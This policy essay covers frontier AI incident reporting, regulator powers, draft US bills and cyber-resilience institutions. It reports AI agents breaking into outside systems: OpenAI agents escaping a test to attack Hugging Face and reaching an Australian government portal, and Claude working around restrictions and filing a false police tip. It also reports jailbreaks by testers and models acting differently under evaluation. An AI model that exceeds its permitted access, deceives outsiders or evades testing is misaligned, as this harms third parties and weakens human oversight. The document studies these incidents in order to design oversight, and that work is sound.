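None of the four break-ins that Anthropic disclosed between 30 July and 9 September caused enough harm to meet SB 53's threshold. The company found no attempt at concealment, so the law's clause on deception would be hard to apply.

In October, Anthropic reported a further, more varied set of cases in *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026). Claude had taken unintended actions on real websites, including some run by US government agencies, and in most cases it had worked around a restriction instead of stopping. The company called the impact minimal but suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations.

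In one of these actions, Claude Haiku 4.5 submitted a false tip about an unsolved murder to a Philadelphia police website in July. The site marked the tip as spam. Fortune reported in October that Anthropic took about two months to detect and report the incident, a delay the police called "unacceptable".

The police had good reason to want to know about the spam tip, because a false tip can waste detectives' time or cast suspicion on an innocent person, but treating it as a catastrophe would be absurd. The duty to notify a victim therefore needs a much lower threshold than the duty to report to a state emergency office.

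### Why labs keep quiet

California's lawsuit against OpenAI gives labs reasons both to disclose incidents and to hide them. The state calls the attack on Hugging Face "entirely foreseeable" and accuses OpenAI of ignoring warning signs (Huo, 2026, *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks*). OpenAI's August report describes in detail several signs the company missed. A lawyer at another lab could reasonably conclude that a vaguer report would have been safer. But the state accuses OpenAI of misleading the public about its safety practices, so saying too little is also a legal risk.

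The suit relies on California's unfair business practices and public nuisance laws. It seeks court orders to change OpenAI's conduct, the return of money or profits gained through the alleged violations, and $2,500 for each violation by each of two defendants, the OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group. If a court counted 53 undisclosed incidents as one violation each, the penalties would total $265,000 across both defendants. But California courts have sometimes counted violations by the number of people misled, and a million misled users would bring the maximum to $2.5 billion per defendant. The court has not ruled on the allegations.

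Whether a lab reports an incident depends on the cost of disclosure as well as the penalty for hiding it. Suppose disclosure would cost a lab 10 in lawsuits and lost customers, while being caught hiding the incident would cost 40. If the chance of being caught is 20%, hiding it costs 8 on average, so the lab does better to hide it. The lab would do better to disclose if legal protection reduced the cost of disclosure to 6, or if the chance of being caught rose above 25%.

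Reputation can influence investigators too. Wijk and colleagues wrote that they knew a harsh report might discourage labs from inviting outsiders in, and that this affected some of their judgement calls in drafting and editing, though they stood by their conclusions. OpenAI could also redact any non-public information, but the investigators wrote in their redaction statement that, except where noted, it had removed nothing important to their conclusions.

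Finally, labs may disagree in good faith about what counts as an incident. If an agent tries a blocked website once and gives up, one lab might call it a loss of control and another might call it routine test data. This could explain some of the difference between OpenAI's 80 incidents and its 27. Without a common definition, a lab that searches thoroughly and defines incidents broadly will seem more dangerous than one that hardly searches.

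### Lessons from aviation

In December 1974 a TWA airliner approaching Washington's Dulles airport descended too early and hit a mountain, killing all 92 people on board. Six weeks earlier, a United crew had misread the same approach and narrowly avoided crashing. United had warned its own pilots, but the warning did not reach TWA's.

The Federal Aviation Administration responded by setting up a scheme for reporting near misses. Pilots were reluctant to send reports to the agency that could suspend their licences, so in 1976 NASA, which has no power to punish them, took over collecting them. NASA removes the names and publishes the lessons. A pilot who reports an unintentional violation within ten days can usually avoid a penalty for it, but not if it involved an accident or a crime.

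An AI version could protect a lab that promptly reports a near miss from penalties based on that report, unless the lab acted deliberately or someone outside it was harmed. OpenAI's discovery on 5 July would have qualified, but the break-in a week later would not. As in aviation, reports should go to a body that does not punish labs. That body should also pass urgent warnings to the other labs within days, since an annual summary would come far too late.

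The forum prefers to leave near misses to voluntary sharing because it worries that broad mandatory reporting would bury important signals and discourage labs from volunteering early warnings. The first worry looks exaggerated at the current scale. Ten labs with 80 incidents each would produce 800 reports, whereas NASA's scheme has handled around 100,000 in a busy year. The second worry is more serious and is the reason for legal protection. Anonymity would be harder to provide than in aviation, because rivals could often guess which of a few labs had sent a report.

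Employees who report dangers also need protection. SB 53 bars developers from retaliating against staff who report certain dangers, but its special protection covers only those whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical incidents. To qualify, they must reasonably believe that the developer has broken the law or that a catastrophic risk poses a specific and substantial danger. An engineer who saw agents leaving notes for one another in May would have struggled to meet that test. Outside evaluators get no protection from retaliation, according to the Institute for Law & AI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53*.

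After a serious incident, an independent investigator should also establish the cause. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*, METR has called for investigators to examine whether particular training runs produced the misbehaviour and whether the developer's remedies would work. That could take months, so METR suggested that narrower inquiries publish the basic facts first. In aviation, the US National Transportation Safety Board can demand evidence and publish its findings without the airline's consent. American law keeps the board's reports out of lawsuits for damages, which makes it easier for companies to cooperate. Victims can still prove the same facts with other evidence.

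### Telling the victims

Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* that OpenAI asked California in August 2026 to strengthen SB 53, a law it had once opposed. As Lehane described the request, a developer would have to give prompt written notice when a model, during development or evaluation, bypasses another organisation's security controls without permission and materially accesses, alters or destroys that organisation's protected systems or confidential information.

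This would cover the Hugging Face incident and probably Anthropic's four break-ins. It would not cover the false police tip if Claude only filled in a public form, because that doesn't breach security. It would also miss harm that a model causes while doing ordinary work inside the lab. The word "prompt" is also open to interpretation.

A better rule would require a lab to give notice within 72 hours of having good reason to suspect that its model acted on someone else's systems without permission and that the owner would want to know. The rule should cover both testing and internal use. The lab could first send a short message with the time, the accounts or pages involved, and a person to call, then add details as it learned more. Because the 72 hours would not start until the lab had reason to suspect something, the rule would also have to require the lab to monitor its agents whenever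 they can reach the internet.

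## Giving government agencies the means and powers to act

An early report does little good if the agency that receives it cannot act. If OpenAI had told an agency on 5 July 2026 that its AI agents had taken over an internal server, officials would have had six days to prevent the break-in at Hugging Face. They would have needed staff who could interpret the agents' logs, access to an unreleased prototype, a secure place to examine it, and the legal power to stop the tests. If the danger had involved a weapon, they might also have needed secret knowledge of how to make such weapons.

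### What an agency needs

Testers need a version of the model without its usual safeguards, because a thief or a clever user may remove them. Testers also need access early enough for the lab to fix any problems they find. If the concern is self-improving AI, they need access before the lab starts using the model in its own research.

Good testers are expensive. Most American civil servants cannot earn more than about $200,000 a year, far less than a frontier lab pays an experienced researcher. An agency can borrow people from the labs, but those people may be reluctant to offend a company they expect to return to.

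Classified knowledge matters most for weapons. A lab cannot easily check whether its model reveals nuclear secrets, since its staff are not allowed to know them. Anthropic therefore worked with the National Nuclear Security Administration, which maintains the US nuclear arsenal. The agency supplied a list of signs that distinguish worrying questions from harmless ones, which staff could use without seeing weapon designs. Anthropic built a filter from the list and reported in August 2025 that it had classified conversations correctly 96% of the time in early tests.

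Moving a model to a secure government facility creates another copy of its weights that could be stolen, so it is usually safer to leave the weights on the lab's servers and give officials a protected connection. But if the test questions are secret, either the government has to send them to the lab's computers or the lab has to send the model to the government's.

An agency's legal powers range from demanding documents to ordering a fix or stopping a model. An agency that can stop a model but has no testers must either rely on what the lab tells it or act on suspicion.

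### How CAISI, UK AISI and the EU AI Office measure up

Britain has the best-resourced testers of the three, and the European Union has by far the strongest legal powers. CAISI has close links to the American security agencies but little money and no power to block anything.

| | CAISI | UK AISI | EU AI Office |
|---|---|---|---|
| Resources | Up to $10 million from Congress in 2024, for its predecessor | About £66 million a year and more than 100 technical staff in 2025 | More than 125 staff in 2025, covering everything from research funding to regulation |
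| Access before release | If the lab agrees | If the lab agrees | Can demand access to a model on the market, but does not approve releases |
| Classified knowledge | Works with defence, energy and intelligence agencies | Works with British security agencies | Little of its own, since member states keep most intelligence |
| Power to block a model | None | None | Can require a company to restrict, withdraw or recall it |

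Voluntary testing has found problems. OpenAI reported in September 2025 that CAISI had discovered two new security flaws in ChatGPT Agent, a product that operates a computer for its user. When combined with a known technique, the flaws let an attacker take over a user's session about half the time. OpenAI fixed them within one business day.

By the end of 2025 UK AISI had tested more than 30 models and found a way past the safeguards of every system it attacked, according to its *Frontier AI Trends Report* (2025). But this was getting harder. For two models released six months apart, the time its experts needed to find a general way around the protections against biological misuse rose from about 10 minutes to more than 7 hours. A single lab could not have produced such a comparison across companies.

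But a lab that disliked the results could stop cooperating with either institute. CAISI's position is especially insecure because no statute establishes it. The Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* points out that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick created it, so a later secretary could close it.

The EU AI Office, by contrast, has legal powers but lacks a technical staff comparable to UK AISI's. It can evaluate a model itself or appoint experts to do so, and the Commission can now fine a company that refuses. In 2025 the Commission set aside about €9 million for outside help with testing for biological, cyber and loss-of-control risks. That pays for useful work but not for a staff like UK AISI's. An obvious remedy is for UK AISI to share its testing methods with the Office, though it would need a lab's consent to pass on anything the lab had shown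 it in confidence.

### Voluntary testing in the United States

In October 2023 President Biden used a 1950 defence law to order developers of the largest models to report their safety tests to the government. President Trump revoked the order on his first day back in office in January 2025. In June 2026 he signed an order setting up voluntary reviews of new frontier models by federal agencies, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026).

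None of Trump's orders requires a lab to hand over a model, but refusing would be risky in practice, as the June export-control order that froze Anthropic's strongest models shows. Export-control law lets the Commerce Department act overnight and exempts most of these decisions from the usual court review. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) describes a bill that would require approval before release as "in effect formalizing" what the administration already does.

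Export controls are a poor substitute for safety powers because they restrict who may use a model without addressing whether it is safe. They can also alarm allies. The British government began studying how losing access to American models would harm it, partly because of the June restriction on Anthropic's Fable 5, according to a Financial Times report cited in *David Sacks says Anthropic’s Dario Amodei wants a ‘DMV for AI’* (Kahn, 2026).

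The White House's Super Intelligence Force, the task force that set the 31 December deadline for labs to hire auditors, also relies on informal pressure. A president can tell such a body to coordinate agencies and pressure companies, but only Congress can authorise new penalties. The Force has influence because the rest of the government could, for example, restrict a lab's exports or cancel its contracts if the lab ignored the Force.

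Informal pressure is fast, but a lab does not know in advance which tests it must pass and cannot tell whether a rival got easier treatment. In the two-lab example, informal pressure may make each lab more careful without giving it any reason to trust the other.

### Four drafts for Congress

By early December 2026 members of Congress had put forward three serious plans for a regulator in the Commerce Department. Sara Jacobs, Celeste Maloy and Don Beyer published an outline of the SAFE AI Act on 19 November. Senator Adam Schiff introduced the MONITOR Act on 3 December (Targeted News Service), and Lori Trahan had revised her FRONTIER Act. The table compares these plans with the draft that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress, which Politico published on 16 October. It draws on the comparison by Hashim and colleagues, the Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs' *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline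 For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026), and Stanciuc's *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (2026).

| | SAFE AI Act draft | MONITOR Act | Revised FRONTIER Act | Anthropic's leaked draft |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who tests | Government evaluators placed inside the labs | Independent verification organisations | Independent verification organisations | Evaluators who register with Commerce; the lab may pay them |
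| Who can block | Commerce Secretary | The regulator, by withholding approval | The federal government | A federal court, if Commerce asks |
| On what showing | The model seems unacceptably dangerous; for an emergency order, a serious and immediate danger | The lab needs approval before it can release | The model is dangerous, but no binding federal standard says what that means | A foreseeable, imminent risk of death or serious injury to more than 50 people, or over $1 billion in damage, from a bioweapon, a cyberattack or an escaped model |
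| State law | States may go further | States may go further | States may go further | Overrides state rules on disclosure, outside evaluation and incident reporting |

Under the SAFE draft, models would be tested before internal use as well as before release. Testing before internal use matters most for self-improving AI. The draft would also let CAISI limit how fast capabilities grow, and make developers liable for their models' unintended actions against outsiders. Its main weakness is that, although the Commerce Secretary would get emergency powers almost at once, most other measures would start after 18 months. If Congress passed it in March 2027, they would begin in September 2028. According to Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark thinks full recursive self-improvement might arrive in 2027.

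It would also need many more people than CAISI's early budget could pay for. If each evaluator cost $400,000 a year, including equipment and overheads, placing ten in each of six labs would cost $24 million a year. That is more than twice what Congress allowed CAISI's predecessor in 2024, but far less than any of the labs spends.

The argument for private verifiers is that nobody yet knows which tests to run, and several competing verifiers might invent better ones than a single agency would. The Washington Examiner opinion piece *The uncomfortable truth behind AI debate* gives this uncertainty about tests as the reason not to simply fund CAISI to do the testing. In a critique of OpenAI's June blueprint, the Institute for Security and Technology (2026) likewise found that the blueprint's most important requirements, including severe-risk evaluations and audits, relied on methods that did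 not exist.

Verifiers might also compete to be lenient. The original FRONTIER Act from July dealt with part of this problem. Commerce would license the verifiers and set minimum standards of skill and independence, according to the Foundation for American Innovation, but each lab would choose its own verifier. The experiment with Indian pollution auditors suggests that who chooses the auditor matters as much as the licence, so the regulator should assign the verifiers. Anthropic's draft is weaker still, since evaluators could certify themselves. Charlie Bullock of the research group LawAI predicted that these evaluators would offer the least bothersome audit at the lowest price.

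The July bill required a developer to hire a verifier only if it had more than $5 billion in revenue and had spent at least $10 billion on development over three years. These thresholds protect small firms from the cost, but a lab could spend $50 billion on a model, keep it for internal research, sell almost nothing and remain exempt. A threshold based on spending alone would be better. The bill set penalties of up to $1 million per violation per day, according to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (2026).

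Other members of Congress have proposed narrower or looser measures. In July, Ted Lieu sponsored a bill that would let the Department of Homeland Security order a company to shut down a model in certain emergencies (Roll Call, *AI companies would need ‘kill switch’ under new bipartisan bill*, 2026). In September, Senate negotiators were working on a bill that would impose a legal duty of care on AI firms, let the federal government block unsafe models, and override state laws (Stan, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, 2026).

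None of these proposals is close to becoming law. The current Congress ends on 3 January 2027, and any bill not passed by then has to start again. Of the three main plans, only the SAFE draft has a Republican sponsor.

### How much proof to require

The drafts differ most over what the government must show before it can stop a model. A simple calculation helps to judge them. Suppose that blocking a model for two weeks would cost its developer and customers $500 million, and the feared catastrophe would cost $10 billion. Blocking is worthwhile if

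*p* × $10 billion > $500 million,

where *p* is the chance that the block prevents the catastrophe. So *p* has to exceed 5%. For a pandemic that would cost $1 trillion, 0.05% is enough.

American courts in civil cases usually ask whether a claim is more likely true than not. A judge who applied that test to the first example would let the model run even if the chance of catastrophe were 40% and the expected loss $4 billion. The words "foreseeable and imminent" in Anthropic's draft could make a judge more likely to apply that test.

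Under that draft, Commerce would have to make its own detailed case, separate from any evaluator's findings, and the court would decide every question "without deference" to Commerce or the evaluator. Hashim reports that the court would also have to consider how a block would harm the developer, its users and the public. Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode objected that the draft does not require the court to weigh the harm of not blocking the model. In the example, the judge would have to count the $500 million but would use the $10 billion only to decide whether the risk was large enough to consider.

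If an agency blocks models that have just over a 5% chance of causing a disaster, about 19 of every 20 blocks will prove unnecessary. Companies will reasonably call that arbitrary. An agency that acts on such a low standard of proof therefore needs to keep its blocks short and decide appeals quickly.

In an emergency, the US Federal Aviation Administration can suspend an airline's certificate immediately. The airline then has two days to challenge the claim that there is an emergency. A separate board must rule on that challenge within five days and decide the whole appeal within 60 days. An AI regulator could have the same power to act immediately, but its orders would lapse after two weeks unless a judge extended them.

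### Amodei's case for an aviation-style regulator

Dario Amodei's *Policy on the AI Exponential* gives the fullest argument for regulating AI like aviation. Amodei writes that Anthropic at first favoured laws that only required labs to disclose their methods and incidents, because nobody knew what form the dangers would take and early rules might have missed them. He now thinks cyber risks have plainly arrived and biological ones may soon follow. He therefore wants outside testers to check models above a threshold of computing power for four dangers: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that speeds up the other three. He thinks the government should be able to block or reverse a release, but only because of these dangers. He adds that stronger rules may be necessary if models come to resemble nuclear materials more than aeroplanes.

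Amodei's essay proposes letting private organisations do the testing, provided the government authorises and inspects them. Anthropic's leaked draft omits that condition and does not empower Commerce to set standards for the evaluators or define a safe model. After the criticism, Anthropic promised to rewrite the part on state laws and suggested that later proposals would deal with some of the other objections. Hashim did praise the draft's provisions on company security and automated research.

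The aviation comparison supports the principle that a company should show its product is safe before the public bears the risk, but aviation's methods work less well for AI. Engineers can learn a wing's strength by bending it until it breaks, while an AI model may behave differently when it is being tested. The FAA can also take years to certify a new airliner whose design will then change little for decades, whereas labs release new models every few months. An AI regulator would have to certify how a lab works as well as each model, and reserve full tests for large jumps in ability.

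Aviation also shows that officials who have the power to block may not use it. The FAA let Boeing employees do much of the 737 MAX's certification on its behalf. After the first crash, in October 2018, an FAA analysis estimated that without a fix the design could cause as many as 15 more fatal crashes over the fleet's lifetime. The agency let the aircraft keep flying while Boeing worked on the software. A second 737 MAX crashed in March 2019, bringing the deaths to 346, and the FAA grounded the fleet only after China and the European Union had done so. A law could reduce this danger by listing findings that automatically trigger a temporary block and requiring officials to give written reasons for lifting it.

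OpenAI also wants binding rules. Lehane called for national requirements based on capability, limited to the few well-funded frontier labs, and urged Congress to act before it adjourned. He did not want the rules used to restrict open-weight models. But OpenAI's June blueprint would let CAISI only recommend changes, giving the government less power to block than Amodei proposes in his essay.

Advocacy groups want government to write the rules as well as enforce them. In a September letter to Senate leaders, Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and other groups, including Consumer Reports and the Future of Life Institute, asked for mandatory standards set by government, compulsory independent audits, and freedom for states to go further. The revised FRONTIER Act would give states that freedom, but it would not create mandatory standards set by government.

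### The objections of David Sacks

David Sacks, an investor who used to be Trump's chief adviser on AI, mocked Amodei's plan as "a DMV for AI", referring to the state offices where Americans queue for driving licences. He argued that models would wait in line for approval while China, which would accept no such limits, caught up. He also accused Anthropic of seeking rules that only it could easily follow, and said that frontier AI was "too powerful to centralize".

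The complaint about queues is a complaint about capacity. Suppose six labs each submit a major model every two months, making 36 a year, and a team needs four weeks to test one. One team could test 13 a year. Three teams could just keep up, but they would fall behind whenever several labs finished at once. Five teams would be busy only a little more than half the time. The Food and Drug Administration is a precedent. In 1992 Congress let it charge companies fees to hire more reviewers, and within about a decade the typical wait for a new drug had roughly halved. CAISI's small budget makes Sacks's prediction more likely to come true, which is a reason to increase it.

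Amodei answered the charge of self-interest by pointing out that many of the rules he supports exempt smaller companies and less capable models. Kahn added that San Francisco still has more than 3,000 restaurants despite its food-safety rules. Both replies have some merit, but AI is already much more concentrated than the restaurant business because entering the field takes billions of dollars of computing power.

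Kahn's answer on China is weaker. He noted that China has stricter rules than America on labelling AI-generated content, but such rules do not delay a frontier model. If American testing took a month and found nothing, the country would lose a month. Whether the delay is worthwhile depends on how often testing finds something serious, and nobody can know that until agencies have tested many more models without safeguards. Sacks's point about centralised power is harder to answer, because a regulator strong enough to stop a dangerous model could also stop one the government simply disliked.

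### Binding law in the states, Europe and Australia

Congress could build on existing state laws. The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) describes the frontier-AI laws that California, New York and Illinois have enacted on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting. None of them requires a lab to get state approval before releasing a model. A state can still use older laws to ask a court to change a lab's conduct, as California has done in its suit against OpenAI. Calvin thinks Anthropic's draft would make such court orders harder to get, because the draft would stop state legislatures and courts from suspending a model on grounds of catastrophic risk.

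Labs often complain, with some reason, that the states will produce conflicting rules. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* found that states and foreign governments still disagreed about key definitions and about whom the rules should cover. Lehane proposes "reverse federalism", in which states copy one another's best rules until Congress adopts the result. This avoids leaving a gap in the meantime. The first version of the Obernolte–Trahan plan, in June, would have suspended state laws on AI development for three years. None of the three main bills in December would override stronger state laws.

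European law gives the Commission much stronger powers than the states' laws give their regulators, but it doesn't require developers to get permission before releasing a model either. The Commission might therefore not discover a danger in an open-weight model until after people had downloaded it.

Australia is planning its own regulator. In June 2026 an OpenAI agent gained unauthorised access to a government portal for Medicare statistics. The government accepted all 18 recommendations of a review into the incident, and on 10 November Prime Minister Anthony Albanese announced six duties for frontier developers, according to *AI Safety Obligations Mandated for Frontier Developers* (Mills, 2026). Developers would have to secure their models, manage serious risks, submit to independent evaluation, report major incidents quickly, publish their safety frameworks, and keep their practices up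 to date. The regulator could impose penalties.

The legislation is due in early 2027, and the government had not settled the thresholds or the size of the penalties when it made the announcement. The six duties do not include getting approval for a release. Australia cannot inspect an American lab without the lab's cooperation, but it can make independent evaluation a condition of doing business in Australia. If the regulator accepted tests by UK AISI or a licensed American verifier, labs would have less reason to leave a fairly small market.

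### When the regulator is also a customer

The American government wants both to use frontier models and to make them safe, and these aims can conflict. Anthropic sought assurances that the military would not use Claude for autonomous weapons or for mass surveillance of Americans. The government refused any restrictions, and the Pentagon designated the company a supply-chain risk. In August 2026 a federal court in California found that a parallel designation under a different law was unconstitutional retaliation for Anthropic's speech. But on 25 September an appeals court upheld the Pentagon's designation by two votes to one, and in October Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case* (2026). The ruling still stood in mid-November, according to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain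 Risk Designation Upheld* (2026).

The majority accepted the government's argument that Anthropic's ability to influence its own models was a security risk. This complicates safety policy because a lab uses the same ability to repair a faulty model or shut down an escaped agent. An army has good reason to worry that a supplier might switch off a system during an operation. But if labs give up that control to win military contracts, someone in government will need the skill and authority to stop a misbehaving model instead.

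A regulator under the same president could also be lenient towards a model the armed forces wanted, or harsh towards a company that had refused them. Even accurate findings may look political. In September 2025 CAISI reported that agents built on the Chinese company DeepSeek's models were on average 12 times as likely as those built on American ones to follow malicious instructions. Lutnick used the report to warn against relying on foreign AI. Even if the tests were sound, a foreign government would hesitate to rely on a tester whose boss also promotes American products.

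This history probably explains the leaked draft, which even bars every agency and official other than Commerce from suspending a model. Hashim thought it showed a company "targeted by a capricious executive branch" and intent on protecting itself. The fear is reasonable, but the draft guards against abuse by making it hard to block any model, including a reckless rival's that Anthropic itself would want blocked.

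Some safeguards against abuse would not slow down an urgent order. A regulator confined to Amodei's list of four dangers could not lawfully block a model over its politics or its maker's contract terms. The law could also forbid the regulator from sharing what it learns in testing with officials who buy AI or plan cyberattacks, except to protect someone from an imminent attack. Models that the government uses should have to pass the same tests, and evaluators with security clearances should test the secret models.

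All three December bills put the regulator in the Commerce Department, which also runs export controls and whose secretary the president can dismiss. The SAFE draft would give the department's staff a permanent place inside every major lab. Private verifiers would make this power harder to misuse, because officials who wanted to punish a company would need an outside body to agree that its model was dangerous. But verifiers would know less about weapons than government scientists do. It would be sensible for government scientists to run the classified tests and for verifiers assigned by the regulator to do the rest. Except in an emergency, the regulator should then need a written finding from the scientists or a verifier before it can block a model. A judge could read the full finding, and the public could read a version with the dangerous details removed.

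## Building defences outside the labs on the model of cybersecurity

A regulator can keep a lab from releasing a dangerous model, but it can do very little about one that thousands of people have already downloaded or that a thief has copied from a lab's servers. Open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download, run and alter, trail the frontier by four to six months, according to UK AISI reporting cited in KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change* (2026). *The AI Security Landscape* (2026), Meserole's testimony to Congress as head of the Frontier Model Forum, describes one way such models can catch up. A developer trains its own model on a stronger model's answers, which transfers the ability but not the safeguards. If the developer then releases its model openly, anyone can misuse it.

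Resilience is meant to work no matter who built the AI. OpenAI modelled the idea on cybersecurity, which also became its first serious test in the autumn of 2026.

### The argument for adapting

Jamie Bernardi, Gabriel Mukobi, Hilary Greaves and colleagues made the general case for defences outside the labs in *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (2024). They describe a chain of events in which somebody develops an ability, it spreads, somebody uses it harmfully, the use does initial harm, and the harm grows into a wider impact. Most AI safety policy acts on the first two steps. Controlling development and spread gets harder as more developers reach a given ability, and it blocks good uses along with bad ones. Adaptation acts on the later steps by avoiding harmful use, defending against it, or remedying the damage. For an attack on a water plant, policing might deter the attacker, well-maintained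 software might keep the attacker out, and manual controls might keep the water running.

Suppose 1,000 people want to use AI to break into companies, and a tenth of them would succeed. Six hundred of the 1,000 use guarded models. The labs' filters stop all 600, but half of those people then switch to open-weight models, so 700 attackers remain and break into 70 companies instead of 100. If the companies halved the attackers' success rate instead, there would be 50 break-ins, without any action by the labs. Doing both would leave 35.

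Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor rely more heavily on adaptation in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), the essay that gave the "normal technology" view its name. They argue that a model often lacks the context needed to determine whether a request is harmful. The same email could be honest marketing or fraud, and the model that writes it has no information about who will send it to whom. The recipient's mail system has more context, so it is the better place for a filter. They also think that restricting powerful AI to a few companies would make society more fragile, because everyone would depend on those few never failing. They expect AI to spread slowly through the economy, since organisations have to test new tools and change how they work, and this would give defenders time.

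The weak point is the last step, when defenders adopt the new tools. Criminals can use AI without the testing a hospital must do first, so attackers may adopt it much sooner than the people they attack. Bernardi and colleagues offered adaptation as a complement to controls on models, which seems the safer position because even an imperfect control can give society a few more months to adapt, which it needs.

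### How cybersecurity built its institutions

On 2 November 1988 Robert Morris, a graduate student at Cornell, released a program that copied itself from computer to computer by exploiting several weaknesses. By a common estimate it infected about 6,000 machines, a tenth of the internet at the time. Administrators worked out fixes but had trouble passing them on, partly because many had disconnected their machines from the network to protect them.

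Within weeks DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, funded the first computer emergency response team (CERT), a coordination centre at Carnegie Mellon University. It took reports, found whoever could fix the problem, and issued warnings. Other countries and companies set up their own teams, which formed an international association in 1990.

The other institutions came more slowly. In 1995 the browser maker Netscape began paying outsiders who reported flaws in its software, a practice now called a bug bounty. A presidential directive in 1998 encouraged each critical industry to set up a centre for sharing warnings, and the banks had one running in 1999. That year, the non-profit MITRE launched Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE), a catalogue that gives each publicly known flaw a single number, so that everyone can tell whether two warnings are about the same flaw. In 2004 the payment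 card companies agreed on a common security standard. Shops that ignored it risked fines or losing the ability to take cards, which gave them a much stronger reason to comply than a certificate would have.

Researchers and software makers also developed a practice called coordinated disclosure. Whoever finds a flaw tells the maker privately and sets a deadline, often 90 days, for publishing it. The initial secrecy keeps the flaw from attackers, and the deadline stops the maker from ignoring it.

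Sixteen years passed between the Morris worm in 1988 and the payment card industry's security standard in 2004. If open-weight models are four to six months behind the leading closed models, people building defences against harm from AI have far less time.

### One flaw from discovery to patch

The Heartbleed flaw of 2014 involved nearly all of these institutions. It was in OpenSSL, free software that a large share of websites used to encrypt their traffic. One feature let a computer check that a connection was still open by sending a short message and asking for it back. The sender stated how long the message was, and OpenSSL did not verify this. An attacker could send a single byte, claim it was 64 kilobytes, and receive up to 64 kilobytes of whatever lay next to it in the server's memory, which might include passwords or the site's secret encryption key.

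1. **Discovery.** Neel Mehta, a security researcher at Google, told the OpenSSL team on 1 April. Within days the Finnish firm Codenomicon found the same flaw independently and reported it through Finland's national response team.
2. **Identification.** The two discoveries received separate CVE numbers, and the catalogue's managers later withdrew one of them.
3. **Repair.** OpenSSL released a corrected version on 7 April, which checked the stated length.
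4. **Attack.** The announcement also told attackers where to look, and the first attacks came within about a day. Someone took the social insurance numbers of about 900 people from Canada's tax agency.
5. **Installation.** Every site had to install the new version and replace any key that an attacker might have copied. A team led by Zakir Durumeric reported in *The Matter of Heartbleed* (2014) that about 3% of the leading secure sites were still vulnerable almost two months later. Only about a tenth of the vulnerable sites had replaced their certificates within a month.
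6. **Reward.** A bounty fund paid Mehta $15,000.

The maker took six days to publish a fix, but users took weeks to install it, and some never finished. AI has helped attackers most at this stage, because they can now turn a published fix into a working attack much faster than most organisations can install the fix.

### What AI has so far

| In cybersecurity | Counterpart for AI | State in December 2026 |
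|---|---|---|
| Emergency response teams | A team that coordinates the response when a model causes harm across several organisations | Partly exists: Carnegie Mellon set up a team for AI security flaws in 2023, but nobody has the job of tracing escaped agents |
| Shared catalogue of flaws | One numbered list of model flaws that all labs use | Missing: a non-profit database collects news of AI incidents, but jailbreaks have no common numbers |
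| Coordinated disclosure | An agreed way to report a model flaw and a deadline for fixing it | Partly exists: labs accept private reports, but have no common procedure for a flaw that affects several of them |
| Industry sharing centres | The Frontier Model Forum's agreement | Exists, for six companies |
| Bug bounties | Payments for finding ways past a model's safeguards | Exists at some labs, including OpenAI and Anthropic |
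| Standards with a commercial penalty | A safety standard that customers or insurers insist on | Planned, through the Standards Authority; the penalty is missing |
| Patches | A way to correct a model after release | Exists for models on a lab's servers; missing for open weights |

In July, OpenAI, as a Hugging Face customer, asked the company about the attack three days before learning that its own agents were responsible. There was no team to trace escaped agents. A response team with reports from both companies might have made the connection sooner, since Hugging Face knew that the attacker was an AI agent and OpenAI had records of agents getting out of a test.

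### Giving defenders the strongest models first

A model that can find software flaws for attackers can also find them for defenders. If defenders get the model first, they can repair some of the flaws before attackers find them. OpenAI's *Strengthening cyber resilience as AI capabilities advance* (2025) announced a programme based on this principle. The company's models had solved 27% of a set of hacking exercises in August 2025 and 76% in November, and OpenAI had begun planning as though each new model might be able to break into well-defended systems.

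By April 2026, when OpenAI published its action plan *Cybersecurity in the Intelligence Age*, the programme was called Trusted Access for Cyber. It sorts users into tiers, from people securing their own code at the lowest to organisations that can protect many others, such as cloud providers and security firms, at the highest. In higher tiers, the model refuses fewer requests, but users face stricter identity checks, security requirements and monitoring. Many small hospitals, school districts and water utilities don't have the staff to use such a model, so OpenAI planned to reach them through security contractors and government programmes.

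Anthropic has a similar programme, Project Glasswing, which began with its Claude Mythos Preview model. NCSC New Zealand's *A new frontier in artificial intelligence* reported that Mythos had already found thousands of serious vulnerabilities. In its plan, OpenAI argued against limiting such models to a very small number of approved partners, because attackers would get comparable tools anyway. A guest commentary for RUSI, a British defence think tank, supports this premise, citing a specialised OpenAI model and progress at the Chinese company 360 Digital Security Group as signs that restricting Mythos would not stop others from developing the same ability.

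But every extra user adds an account that someone could steal or resell. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) named illegal resellers as one of the attackers' sources of model access. How well the tiers work therefore depends on how well labs check who is behind each account, and a lab that wants more customers has a reason to make those checks quick.

How much a head start achieves depends mostly on how fast people can make repairs. Suppose a new model finds 1,000 serious flaws in some widely used software, and its maintainers can fix 150 a month. If a comparable open-weight model arrives after four to six months, they will have fixed between 600 and 900, leaving 100 to 400 for attackers to find. A model even better at finding flaws would only lengthen the maintainers' queue. Doubling the number of repairs they can make and test each month would let them fix all 1,000 in less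 than four months.

Repairs have sped up. The NCSC's head, Richard Horne, said that the Linux kernel project had patched more than a thousand vulnerabilities in a month (Martin, 2026, *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief*). The backlog then shifts to the people who have to install the patches. The Record reported that the NCSC's chief technology officer, Ollie Whitehouse, had told organisations to prepare for a "patch wave".

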